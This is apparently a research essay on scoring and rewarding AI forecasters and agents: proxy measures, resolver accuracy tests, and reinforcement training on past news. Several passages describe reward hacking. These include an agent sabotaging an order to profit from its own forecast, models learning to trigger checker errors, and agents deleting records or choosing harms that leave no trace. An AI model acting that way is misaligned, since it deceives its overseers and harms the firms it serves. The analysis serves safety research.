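GDP mostly counts paid work. If two parents stop looking after their own children and pay each other to do it, GDP rises, although the children get no more care. A market that predicts this rise has made no factual mistake, but GDP is a poor guide to welfare. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

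Happiness surveys capture something that GDP misses, but interested parties could bribe the pollsters or campaign to change how people use the scale. Life expectancy is harder to falsify, but it leaves out most of what makes a life good.

A proxy can be misleading even when nobody cheats. Suppose that each available action has a true value and a score, that the score equals the true value plus an independent random error, and that values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an agent takes the higher-scoring of two actions, the score exceeds the true value by 0.4 on average. If it takes the highest-scoring of 100, the score exceeds the true value by 1.8 on average. The agent still does better by searching more widely, but its average score is twice the average true value of the actions it takes. The result is worse if a few actions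 can raise the score enormously without creating any value, because a wide search will tend to find them.

Hanson answers such complaints in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*. He argues that every political system has some measure that determines who wins, and that in a democracy it is votes, which politicians already try to game. He adds that people must combine all their values into a single scale anyway if they want to choose consistently. He would use one standard measure for nearly all large decisions, and in the later version of his paper he calls for independent agencies with enough overlap and monitoring to deter most corruption.

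This is a good defence of futarchy against other forms of government, but it is less reassuring about AI agents. They may examine far more options than a legislature and act on them before anyone has revised the measure. Kenton and colleagues expect that more capable agents may exploit loopholes in their objectives more efficiently, which would leave people less time to intervene.

### The same forecasts can serve opposite goals

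An agent that weighs its options carefully needs two things: the probability of each outcome *o* after each action *a*, and a number for how much it wants that outcome. It then picks the action with the highest expected value:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Checking forecasts against events can correct an agent's probabilities *P* but provides no information about its wants *U*. In the earlier example, action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B succeeds 20% of the time, so an agent that wants success takes A and a saboteur takes B. Both can report these probabilities accurately. Each then gets the best possible expected Brier score for the action it takes, and better forecasts would make the saboteur more dangerous.

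Kenton and colleagues distinguish an agent's intent (what it is trying to do) from its competence at doing it. An agent with good intent can still cause harm by mistake. Forecasting tests measure part of an agent's competence. Intent is much harder to measure because researchers do not know how to define it mathematically for an AI system, and asking the system what it is trying to do helps only if researchers can trust the answer.

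Whether an agent's statements are true also doesn't determine whether its conduct is acceptable. Blackmail often relies on a true statement, such as an accurate account of a supplier's affair. An agent that publishes a customer's medical records may publish nothing false. An agent can also mislead people with true statements alone, for instance by telling a buyer about the two safety inspections a machine passed but not the one it failed. Conversely, a security team may use an agent to send its staff fake phishing emails, which contain lies the employer has approved.

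Bengio responds by proposing a predictor with no goals. He argues that serious deliberate harm requires both the capability and the intention to cause it, and he compares his predictor to the laws of physics, which have no preference for one state of the world over another. If the design works, the predictor will have no harmful intentions, but a user still could. An accurate predictor makes it easier for such a user to poison a reservoir, for example, unless a guardrail blocks the answer, as in LawZero's toxin example.

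For agents that do have goals, a duty to be truthful makes bad goals harder to pursue. If the saboteur must honestly answer "which action is more likely to succeed?", the manager will see that the saboteur is about to take the wrong one. Many harmful plans also depend on secrecy. The protection fails if nobody asks, if the agent may refuse to answer, or if it acts before anyone can respond. It also doesn't prevent harm that the people in charge are willing to accept.

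### Outcomes that nobody can score

A correct forecast of human extinction can never earn its author anything. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity dies out this century. A trader who puts the chance at 10% has no reason to buy it even for one cent, because she could never spend the dollar. She would sell it for one cent, because she keeps the cent for as long as she lives. The price therefore stays close to zero, whatever traders believe.

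Smaller disasters distort prices less. If traders think a war has a 20% chance and would halve the value of money, they will pay only about 11 cents for a contract that pays $1 if war breaks out. A separate bet on what money would buy after the war would let an observer recover the 20% estimate from the price, but this correction is impossible when the disaster makes money worthless.

The delay alone discourages honest forecasters. Correcting a price that is 10% too low earns 10% if the answer arrives in a year, but only about 0.5% a year if it takes 20 years. In his response to Suri, Hanson argues that anyone who judges policies by their long-term effects has to estimate those effects somehow, and he sees no reason to expect markets to do it worse than the alternatives. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to train an agent this year on the results of its decisions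 in 20 years.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that bettors' irrationality is a bigger problem than the difficulty of collecting winnings. People who exaggerate the risk of a catastrophe gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens. The post recommends betting on near misses, such as a large meteor that passes between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or an accident in a biology laboratory. These happen often enough that overly optimistic bettors would lose money too. A firm could apply this to its agents by scoring forecasts of how many unauthorised payments its gate will stop each month. Someone would still have to estimate how often a near miss turns into a disaster, and betting on near misses cannot test that estimate.

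In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson suggests trading something that keeps its value until just before a disaster. He imagines a shelter in a mine with years of food, 40 expert hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and 30 amateurs. Traders could buy a ticket for an amateur's place on a certain date, valid only if, say, the United States and Russia have just broken off diplomatic relations. They could also buy a ticket to a matching holiday resort on the same terms. Both prices would rise with the chance of a diplomatic break, but only the shelter price would also rise with the chance that a disaster follows, so comparing the two would isolate traders' fear of disaster. Hanson admits that someone would have to subsidise the shelter. One reader objected that in a crisis the people in power would confiscate the tickets.

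Another approach is to pay the pessimist in advance. *Betting on bad futures* describes a bet in which Alice, who fears the world will end, receives money now and repays it with interest and a penalty if the world survives. If she puts the chance of survival at 90% and we ignore interest, she should be willing to repay up to $111 for every $100 she receives. The repayment she accepts is therefore evidence of her beliefs, but it is poor evidence if she is short of cash, because she might then accept the same terms even if she didn't fear the world ending.

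*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Like the self-resolving markets described earlier, this approach has no way to correct a mistake that the later bettors share. A market could also pay according to the verdict of a trusted panel that examines models of, for example, a nuclear winter. The bettors would then be predicting the panel's verdict, and the quality of the result would depend on how well the panel judges a disaster it has never observed.

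### Rewards for causing rare events

Scoring can fail in a more dangerous way when forecasters can influence the event. If traders think an assassination is 1% likely, a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs one cent. An assassin who buys the contract and then kills the target makes a 9,900% return, while a bodyguard who bets 99 cents against the assassination and then prevents it makes about 1%.

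One proposed fix for futarchy evens out these returns with deposits and loans. Someone who bets that the event will happen must also deposit 98 cents, which the market later returns. Someone who bets against it pays only one cent and borrows the other 98.

| Bettor, with the event priced at 1% | Return in an ordinary market | Return with deposits and loans |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on the event and causes it | 9,900% | 100% |
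| Bets against the event and prevents it | 1% | 100% |

The repair also reduces the return for people who honestly foresee an unlikely event, and it doesn't remove the danger. The assassin still makes 99 cents on each contract and the bodyguard one cent, so an assassin with plenty of money can buy more contracts.

AI agents could face the same incentive in training. Suppose an agent's reward is based on how much its forecast improves on an earlier one, measured by the log score, and the earlier forecast gives an order a 5% chance of arriving late. If the agent raises this to 99% and then sabotages the order by canceling it, its reward is ln(0.99/0.05), or about 3.0. If it lowers the forecast to 1% and makes sure the order arrives on time, its reward is about 0.04, roughly one-seventieth as much.

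*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) identifies which proper scoring rules avoid this problem. These rules depend on what the person paying for the forecasts wants to happen, so they bring values back into the scoring of facts. They are also expensive, and in the worst case their cost relative to an ordinary method grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. A simpler precaution is to keep forecasting away from any system that can affect the event, but this rules out rewarding agents for forecasts about their own work.

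### Good results from bad decisions

An action with a 5% chance of disaster has a 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, chance of going well 20 times in a row. Suppose an auditor first thinks that an action is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry this 5% risk. After 20 uses without an accident, she should still think there is a 26% chance that it carries the risk. Rarer disasters take much longer to rule out. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 uses without an accident.

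Choosing agents by their results can make matters worse. Suppose a shortcut has a 95% chance of earning $1,000 and a 5% chance of losing $100,000, so it loses $4,050 per use on average. A careful method always earns $500. A firm tests 100 agents that take the shortcut and 100 careful ones, 20 times each, and keeps the 30 with the highest profits. About 36 of the reckless agents will have had no accident and earned $20,000 each, while every careful agent will have earned $10,000. The firm will most likely keep only reckless agents, even though all its profit figures are correct.

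With enough trials, rewards based on results would show that the shortcut is dangerous, since 1,000 uses would produce about 50 disasters. But the firm would have to suffer those disasters, and some disasters are too serious to allow even once.

A reviewer can instead judge the agent's process: what it knew, what it checked and which risks it accepted at the time. She can then penalise a reckless order that happened to arrive and excuse a careful one that a storm delayed. She can also penalise a reckless choice the first time the agent makes it, before any disaster has occurred. Many of her questions have factual answers. For example, she may be able to check in the logs whether the agent read the stock record before ordering and whether a manager approved the payment. But whether a 5% risk of losing $100,000 is worth accepting for $1,000 depends partly on how much risk the firm wants to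 take.

Judging the process gives up much of the advantage of judging outcomes, which can be checked as facts, such as whether a delivery arrived. Reviewers can prefer a bad plan because it is well written. They may also reject a good method because it is unfamiliar, which would limit an agent that has found something better than its reviewers know. If rewards depend on the explanation, an agent may learn to produce convincing explanations that have little to do with how it chose. Kenton and colleagues similarly warn that language agents need incentives to explain themselves truthfully. And if all the reviewers believe that a dangerous step is safe, they will never discover their mistake from the good marks they give the agent for taking it.

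Outcomes can help with this last problem if the firm collects them over many decisions. Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 actions and consider each one 1% likely to fail. If their estimates are right, about ten should fail. If 30 fail, and the failures are independent, the reviewers have probably underestimated the risk, because bad luck is very unlikely to explain that many failures. The firm can then correct the reviewers without punishing any agent for one unlucky result. This method works for common failures that the firm can tolerate, but catastrophes are again too rare.

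### How facts narrow a dispute

Facts can still rule out some of the reasons given for a decision that also depends on values. If an agent defends an expensive order by saying that the port is on strike, and the port's records show that the strike has ended, that defence fails whether or not people agree about how much the firm should spend.

People can also settle a question of value in advance by making a rule, such as the $10,000 approval threshold described earlier. Whether the agent kept the rule is then a question of fact. An auditor with the approval records can answer it without deciding whether the order was wise, and a profitable result doesn't excuse a breach. However, this method covers only conduct that somebody thought to regulate.

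Sometimes a fact can settle a dispute between people whose values differ. Suppose Ann and Ben manage the purchasing agent and disagree about whether it may use a supplier that saves $2,000 per order but delivers late more often. Ann would pay $5,000 to avoid a late delivery, and Ben would pay $12,000. Ann should therefore accept an increase of up to 40 percentage points in the chance of a late delivery, and Ben up to about 17. If delivery records show that the new supplier adds 10 points, both should agree to the change. If it adds 30, Ann should accept and Ben should refuse, and more delivery records won't resolve their disagreement. Someone with authority over the agent then has to decide how much a late delivery matters.

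## Controlled tests: how accurately machines establish what happened

Delivery records can narrow a dispute like Ann and Ben's only if someone reads them correctly. People can check the records for a few hundred questions, but training by reward may need many thousands, so developers have begun to use language models as resolvers. A resolver's mistakes carry over into any reward, gate or audit that relies on its verdicts.

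### A resolver with a human check

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the company FutureSearch had language models write questions about the last months of 2025 and settle them in January 2026. One question asked whether Poland or Romania would confirm a Russian drone or missile incursion into its airspace. Other models filtered the drafts, keeping a question only if they rated it "great" for both quality and clarity and were nearly certain that an AI agent could settle it. After filtering and removing duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained.

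Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with different instructions, searched the web and gave a verdict on each question. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker. The final verdicts were 436 yes, 1,058 no and five annulments, which declare that a question has no valid answer and leave forecasts on it unscored.

An expert forecaster then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average, and found four errors. These were a wrong "yes", a wrong "no", and two verdicts on questions that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Their estimate is higher than the 4% found in the sample because they initially assumed every error rate was equally likely, which is equivalent to adding two imaginary verdicts, one wrong and one correct (5/102).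 Counting only the wrong "yes" and the wrong "no" as errors, the same method gives 2.9%.

The resolver was much worse at annulment than at choosing between yes and no. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, and the resolver had annulled only one of them. All three lacked the required data, because a US government shutdown had halted collection for one and the permitted sources for the other two did not publish the necessary figures. If the same share of all 1,499 questions deserved annulment, the resolver should have annulled about 45, not five. All five annulments came from Opus, which saw only the disputed questions, so the system had no way to correct the three Gemini copies when they agreed on a verdict for an unanswerable question.

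Gemini also tended to accept the short extracts on a search page without checking whether the question allowed that source. One question was whether the US transport department would list any new road-safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini checked the current page, found a "last updated" date within that period and gave a verdict. Depending on its instructions, Opus either concluded that nobody could verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right dates.

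Another question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. This reasoning works for a US attack on Greenland, which newspapers would report, but not for entries in a government database.

### Three models, a vote and a debate

Asking several different models might catch such mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested this on 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade on future events. The questions came from a collection called KalshiBench. The test used DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-5 nano in the text but GPT-4o in the tables. For each question, all three models received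 the same web sources, up to ten, and answered yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.2% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after debate | 76.1% |

Answering "no" every time would have scored 59%. The best vote beat the best single model by one percentage point, or 12 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

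Disagreement among the models was still a useful sign of error. Unanimous verdicts were right 88% of the time and split verdicts only 58%, so a firm could send the 211 split questions to a person. But the models were unanimous on about 114 of the 203 questions that the majority vote got wrong, and a person who reviewed only the split questions would miss all of those errors. A stricter rule is to accept a verdict only if the models agree and their average confidence is above 0.91, the median for these questions. Such verdicts were right 98% of the time, but the rule leaves more than half of the questions for people to settle.

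Many of the shared errors began with missing evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered "no". Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass a certain level during 2025. It did, but the packet contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered "no". In each of the four examples Kota gives of errors that arose without debate, the event had happened and every model answered that it had not. Four chosen examples cannot establish a general bias, but Gemini's mistake about the sanctions list came from the same reasoning. The models also had no way to answer that the evidence was insufficient.

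In the debate, each model read the other two models' reasoning and could then change its answer. The detailed results don't support Kota's explanation for the low accuracy, which is that confident but mistaken models persuaded others to abandon correct answers. The models changed only 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. They were also less accurate before the debate began. Their unanimous first answers were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the voting test, though the debate's different prompts may explain part of this gap. There is therefore no sign that debate helped, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the low accuracy.

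### A vendor's own result

Chainlink, which supplies oracles to blockchain software, reports higher accuracy for its own prototype. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) reports that the system, running on GPT-4o, correctly settled 89.3% of 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket, a large prediction market. It was right on 99.7% of sports questions, 85.0% of cryptocurrency questions and 84.3% of political ones. For comparison, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that people's answers to UMA, the oracle Polymarket relies on, are 98.2% accurate.

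Chainlink has a commercial interest in the result. It tested only markets with more than $100,000 in trades, which probably receive more press coverage than most. Kota adds that the test did not exclude events whose outcomes GPT-4o might have learned in training. The system had trouble with counting and the order of events, for example when asked whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. Vass and colleagues point out that news articles rarely contain such counts, because few readers want them.

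Newer models would probably do better in all three tests. However, better reasoning alone cannot recover a fact that the search never returned.

### What random errors do to a forecast

As with Samantha's ratings, a forecaster does best to predict the resolver's verdict, errors included. If an event has a true chance *p* and the resolver flips a share *e* of its verdicts at random, the chance of a "yes" verdict is

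*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

With *e* at 4.9% and *p* at 1%, this is 0.049 + 0.902 × 0.01, or about 5.8%. A forecaster who correctly believes that the chance is 1% therefore gets a better expected score by reporting 5.8%. (With the 2.9% rate that leaves out missed annulments, the best report is 3.9%.)

The errors cancel out for an event with a 50% chance, so the best forecast stays at 50%, but for rare harms, false reports outnumber true ones. Suppose an agent places 10,000 orders and 100 of them cause harm. The resolver would correctly report about 95 of these, but it would also report harm in about 485 of the 9,900 harmless orders, so only about one in six of its reports of harm would be true.

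This is a serious problem for a gate that has to tell small risks apart. An action with a 1% chance of harm is ten times as dangerous as one with a 0.1% chance, but the best-scoring forecasts for them are 5.8% and 5.0%. A gate with a 1% threshold would block every action, because even a perfectly safe one would get a forecast of 4.9%.

A developer who knew the flip rate, *e*, could recover the true chance by subtracting *e* from the forecast and dividing the result by 1 − 2*e*. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested a similar correction in mathematics training, with a checker that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. Models trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as models trained on accurate rewards.

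In that experiment the researchers set the error rates themselves. The human check by Bosse and colleagues puts the error rate between 1.6% and 9.8%, a range too wide for rare events. If the flip rate is 1.6%, a learned forecast of 5.8% implies a true chance of 4.3%. If the flip rate is 5.8%, the same forecast implies a true chance of zero. Measuring a rate of about 5% to within half a percentage point would take roughly 7,000 manual checks, or 1,500 hours at 13 minutes each.

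### Why systematic errors are worse

With random flips, the more dangerous action still gets the higher forecast. But *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that errors in real data are often systematic. For example, a resolver might never report a false harm but miss two thirds of real ones because nobody wrote about them. The table shows the best-scoring forecast under each kind of error.

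| True chance of harm | 4.9% of verdicts flipped at random | Two thirds of harms overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 16.7% |

The resolver that overlooks harms is more dangerous for a gate than the one that flips 4.9% of verdicts, because it makes risks look smaller than they are. Yet it looks much more accurate, since it gives a wrong verdict in only 0.7% of cases when a harm has a 1% chance. It can also reverse the order of risks. For example, a well-reported harm with a 5% chance would keep its forecast of 5%, while a poorly reported one with a 10% chance would get 3.3%. Collecting more verdicts would only make the forecaster more confident in the wrong numbers.

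Errors that a model can learn to trigger are worse still. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word, and its accuracy stopped improving at 64%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% under an accurate checker. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

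Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and likewise concluded that a model's ability to exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors can still do harm. One Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, instead of 76%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

A system that only forecasts cannot trigger errors in this way if the resolver never sees its forecast, as in Turtel and colleagues' work. It can still learn patterns in the resolver's answers, such as a tendency to answer "no" about obscure events. According to Gupta and Joshi, when errors depend on the question and the model cannot trigger them, they either gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage.

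An agent that takes actions can affect what the resolver finds. If it is rewarded whenever the resolver reports no harm, training may favour harmful actions that leave no public trace. Similarly, if a question is annulled without penalty when the record is missing, the agent gains by deleting the record of a bad order. The firm can prevent this by treating a missing record as a failure whenever the agent was responsible for keeping it.

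### What the tests leave out

All three tests used questions that were easier to settle than most. Bosse and colleagues kept about one in nine of their draft questions, Chainlink chose heavily traded markets, and Kalshi settles its markets from sources named in advance. Someone who supervises an agent has less choice about which questions to settle, because an action can cause harm whether or not a good source records it. Dropping the questions on which resolvers disagree would make the remaining verdicts more accurate, but the agent would learn mainly about well-reported events.

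Contested events need a separate test. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions whose proposed answers traders had disputed. The models' verdicts matched the final ruling in 71% to 90% of cases. These rulings can come from a vote among holders of UMA's digital token, so a match doesn't prove the verdict was correct. In one dispute, traders could all see what Ukraine's president had worn to a NATO summit but disagreed about whether it was a suit.

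Developers can't easily screen out such questions in advance either. When Wen and colleagues asked four models to predict from a question's wording whether traders would dispute it, accuracy ranged from 40% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

None of the three tests included an adversary. Kota warns that a planted article could mislead all the models at once, since they share the same evidence, and a vote among them would then offer little protection. People have more reason to plant such articles once the verdicts decide who gets paid.

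The tests also covered only public events, and a web search cannot confirm private ones such as the purchasing agent's order for 400 bearings.

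## Training experiments: reward from how events turned out

News archives describe thousands of events whose outcomes are already known. A developer can use them to train a forecasting model without access to anyone's private records, provided the model's input includes only what people knew before each event. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which the same group later used in its comparison of scoring rules.

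### From an old news article to a reward

The method works as follows:

1. A program picks a past date, the cutoff, and removes all articles published after it, along with any that lack a reliable date.
2. From the remaining articles, it writes a yes/no question about something that should be settled within days or weeks of the cutoff.
3. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later articles and decides whether the event happened. This resolver is frozen, meaning that training never changes it, and it never sees the forecasts. The program drops questions that the resolver can't settle with high confidence.
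4. The model in training reads the question and the old articles and makes four separate attempts. Each attempt consists of written reasoning followed by a probability.
5. The program gives each probability a log score, based on the resolver's verdict.
6. It subtracts the average score of the four attempts from each score. The result is the attempt's advantage.
7. Training makes the whole text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

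The program prepares all the questions and verdicts in advance, so training doesn't have to wait for anything to happen.

Suppose the question is whether a port strike will end before 1 March, and the four attempts put the chance at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the strike ends in time, their log scores are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, with an average of −0.81. The last attempt therefore has an advantage of −0.22 + 0.81 = 0.59.

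| Forecast | Advantage if the strike ends | Advantage if it continues | Average if 60% of such strikes end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.79 | +0.59 | −0.24 |
| 40% | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| 60% | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| 80% | +0.59 | −0.79 | +0.04 |

On any single question, the most confident forecast in the right direction gets the largest advantage. The accurate forecast of 60% comes out ahead only on average, over many similar questions. This makes the training signal noisy, and training will sometimes reinforce a bad argument that happened to lead to a good guess. Comparing attempts at the same question removes some of the noise, because a surprising event lowers most of the scores together, but it can't correct the resolver's mistakes.

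### Results on Metaculus questions

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. They tested it on 500 more questions made the same way and on 293 that people wrote for Metaculus. All the test forecasts used cutoffs from 1 February 2025 onwards.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
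|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Same model after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

On the Metaculus questions, training lowered the Brier score by 27% and roughly halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. Asking the untrained small model seven times and taking the median barely helped, so reduced random variation explains little of the improvement.

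However, the starting point was low. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an average log score of −0.69. The untrained Qwen3-32B did worse on the log score, averaging −0.72 on the Metaculus questions. The larger model had no forecasting training either, so the comparison shows that training can make up for size on this task, but a trained 235-billion-parameter model might do better still. After training, the stated probabilities still differed from the observed frequencies by about ten percentage points on average, which gives little assurance that a gate could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

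All four authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the data pipeline, so they have a commercial interest in good results. The company's later paper describes the pipeline's software as proprietary, and the company's web page for the earlier paper *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) advertises custom models. The company has published the training data and the trained model, so other researchers can check the results.

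### What the choice of scoring rule changes

In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, and varied only the reward. They tried the log, Brier and spherical scores and two "beta" scores, all of which are strictly proper. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that an event that happened was given a higher probability than one that didn't, so random guessing would score 50%.

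| Reward during training | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

In theory, all five rules reward the same honest report, but the trained models differed because a few hundred training steps are far from enough to reach the theoretical optimum and each rule gives different weight to the same mistake. The differences in accuracy are small, though. When Turtel and colleagues ran the log and Brier training three times each, with different random choices, the Brier-trained models scored between 0.164 and 0.168, a wider range than the gap between the two rules' averages (0.165 for log and 0.166 for Brier). The log-trained models were still better calibrated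 on average, with a calibration error of 0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier-trained models.

Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each model's improvement into the effects of less bias, less noise and more information. "Bias" is the tendency to give forecasts that are too high or too low overall, "noise" is variation unrelated to the outcomes, and "information" is the extent to which forecasts follow the outcomes. For the log-trained model, less bias lowered the Brier score by 6.1% of the untrained model's score, less noise by 2.6% and more information by 1.3%. For the Brier-trained model, the reductions were 5.8% from less bias, 0.4% from less noise and 3.7% from more information.

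More than half of each improvement therefore came from correcting the overall level of the forecasts. Only 27% of the training questions had the answer "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Much of what the models learned may have been that most events proposed in such questions don't happen. That would mislead the purchasing agent if 95% of its orders arrive on time. The smaller gain in information is more likely to be useful elsewhere, but the experiment tested only questions from the same source.

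A firm can reduce noise by asking a model for several forecasts and taking the median. For the untrained model, the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the gain from Brier training. If a gate uses only one forecast, the steadier log-trained model may be the better choice.

### Why forecasts drift towards 0 and 1

The standard version of this training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. This keeps the updates at a similar size, but it can remove the incentive to report an honest probability.

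Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and two attempts forecast 90% and 100%. Under the Brier score, the 100% forecast does better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't. On average it does worse by 0.01, so training should favour 90%. But after the division, the better attempt always has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the gap between their scores. The 100% forecast then has an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

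Turtel, Franklin and colleagues observed this drift in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with the Brier score as the reward. When trained with the division, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. The share was 7.9% when it was trained without the division. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, the model trained with the division called the chance "extremely low, almost zero" in its reasoning and answered 0.000.

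Extreme forecasts can be reasonable, since many questions on prediction markets have almost certain answers, but the forecasts of exactly zero are a fault. They are dangerous for a gate because an action with a forecast harm of zero passes at any threshold. Without the division, the model began to mix Chinese into its English answers and to write broken sentences. Turtel and colleagues then added penalties for such text and trained on 100,000 further questions. Some broken sentences remained, and 13.1% of the forecasts were in the extreme tenths. *Future-as-Label* and the August 2026 comparison both leave out the division.

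Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point to another cause. An outcome is always 0 or 1, even if the chance beforehand was 60%. When there are few similar events to average over, a model that trains on them for long enough can learn to match the outcomes without weighing the evidence. They also warn that a model can earn a good reward without sound reasoning more easily on yes/no questions than in other kinds of training.

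Some researchers propose adding market prices to the reward. In one earlier scheme, if a market put the chance at 60% and the event happened, any forecast between 60% and 75% counted as correct. Using market prices discourages extreme forecasts, and the prices have so far been more accurate than the models' own forecasts. On 1,265 test questions in the 2025 experiment, Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151 (lower is better), compared with 0.190 for the best trained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. But a model that only learns to copy a market will not beat it, and there are no markets for most of the things an agent does.

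### When the future leaks into the past

Any test on past events can go wrong if information from after the cutoff reaches the model. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several ways this happens.

The most obvious way for later information to leak is through old documents. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. Websites often update a page without changing its date. Even correctly dated articles can leak later information, because today's search engine selects them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

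Later information can also come from the model's memory. Developers state a knowledge cutoff for each model to warn users that later information may be missing, not to guarantee that it is. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in October. The researchers recommend using the model's release date as the safe limit.

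By that standard, the *Future-as-Label* test is not fully secure. Its test forecasts begin on 1 February 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 that April, so the model's original training data could include some of the outcomes. The untrained model would have had the same leaked information, so leakage alone can't explain why the trained one did better, unless training taught the model to use that information.

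A question can also give away its own answer. Suppose researchers in 2025 test a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have been settled as "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for reasons like this. This problem is worse when a program writes the questions from later news. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask unless a body had been found there.

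*Future-as-Label* avoids this last problem by writing its questions from articles published before the cutoff. Its filter could still cause a milder version. Newspapers report an event when it happens, but may publish nothing when it doesn't. If the resolver is less confident when it finds no coverage, the filter will drop more questions with the answer "no", and the model will learn from a sample in which events happen too often.

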